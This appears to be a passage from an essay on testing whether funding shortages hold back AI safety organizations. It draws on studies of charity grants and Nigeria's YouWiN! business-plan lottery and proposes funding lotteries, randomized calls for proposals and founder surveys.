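Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014) made this kind of comparison in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, using 5,071 applications to a British lottery fund whose median grant was about £139,000. Committees did not always fund the highest-scoring proposals, so some charities with similar scores got grants and others did not. The researchers also compared strong applications that lost at crowded meetings with weaker ones that won at quiet meetings.

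Total income, including the grant, rose by about 50 percent at charities that had been receiving £10,000 to £100,000 a year, but grants had no clear effect on the largest charities. After adjustment for other differences, charities with grants were about 27 percent less likely to disappear at any given time, though Andreoni and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive. The method would suit AI safety funders that hold grant rounds and keep applicants' scores. But all these charities already existed, so the results do not show whether grants create new ones.

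A lottery among proposals near the funding cutoff would give a clearer answer, because chance alone would decide who got the money. Nigeria's government ran such a lottery on a large scale as part of YouWiN!, a business plan competition it launched in 2011 for people aged 40 or younger. The competition received almost 24,000 applications. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, followed the results for five years.

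Judges spent about ten minutes on each application and chose 6,000 people for a four-day course. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes on each full business plan. The best plans won outright. McKenzie dropped the weakest of the remaining semi-finalists and ran a lottery among the other 1,841, which picked 729 more winners. Winners received about $50,000 on average in four payments, and the last two depended on meeting modest targets for sales and hiring. Those who lost the lottery had taken the same course, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups.

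Among applicants who wanted to start a new business, 54 percent of the losers were running one after three years. Winning raised this share by 37 percentage points, to about 91 percent, so roughly 54 of every 100 winners would have been in business without the grant. After five years, in the middle of a recession, the difference was still 24 points. Winning also raised the share with at least ten workers after three years by 23 points, from a base of 11 percent.

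McKenzie found that the extra founders had similar education to the other founders and did about as well on tests of memory, reasoning and persistence. They should have been less able if the best founders always found money on their own. The grants seem to have worked mainly by letting people buy equipment and hire staff, since winners gained no more confidence or mentors than losers did.

This is strong evidence that a lack of money can hold back many capable founders, even when they are selected quickly and imperfectly. It is weaker evidence that AI safety has such founders. Fewer than 3 percent of the losing new-business applicants got a formal loan or outside investment in any given year, so money was probably much scarcer for them than for an engineer in San Francisco. Many winners planned poultry or catfish farms, where sales would soon show whether the business worked. An AI safety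 organization can survive on grants for years without reducing any risk, so evaluating a funding lottery in this field would require independent reviews of the work as well as a count of the surviving organizations.

An AI safety funder could fund its clear favorites, reject weak or dangerous proposals, and choose among the rest by lottery. It would lose little by doing so if its staff could not reliably rank the teams in the middle. But there are so few teams that even several funders combining their lotteries would detect only large effects. By a standard calculation, about 20 winning teams and 20 losing teams would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as Nigeria's. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent would take nearly 400 teams in each group, more than three times the number of organizations on McAleese's lists.

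Lotteries miss people who never apply, but randomly timed calls for proposals could reach them. A funder could group its subjects into similar pairs, open a call in one randomly chosen subject from each pair, and open the other a year later. Judges who did not know which calls were open would then score all the proposals the funder received in both subjects. An open call should bring in many additional good teams if founders are discouraged, but few if founders are scarce. The call would need to stay open long enough for people to leave their jobs, and the funder would need to check that they had not switched subjects to fit it. Assigning new grantmakers to randomly chosen subjects would test the staffing explanation in the same way.

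A survey could find would-be founders directly if it started from something other than a list of applicants, such as everyone who finished MATS in certain years or everyone who asked an incubator for information. It could ask whether they had considered starting an organization, how far they got and what they did instead. Any reasons they gave would still be unreliable, because it is easier to blame a funder than to admit losing interest.

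A real offer would be more convincing. The surveyors could randomly choose half of the people who had considered founding an organization and offer each of them $25,000 and a guaranteed decision on a seed grant within two months. If 50 people accepted, the first payments would total $1.25 million, about 0.125% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to technical safety, security and building the field in 2026.
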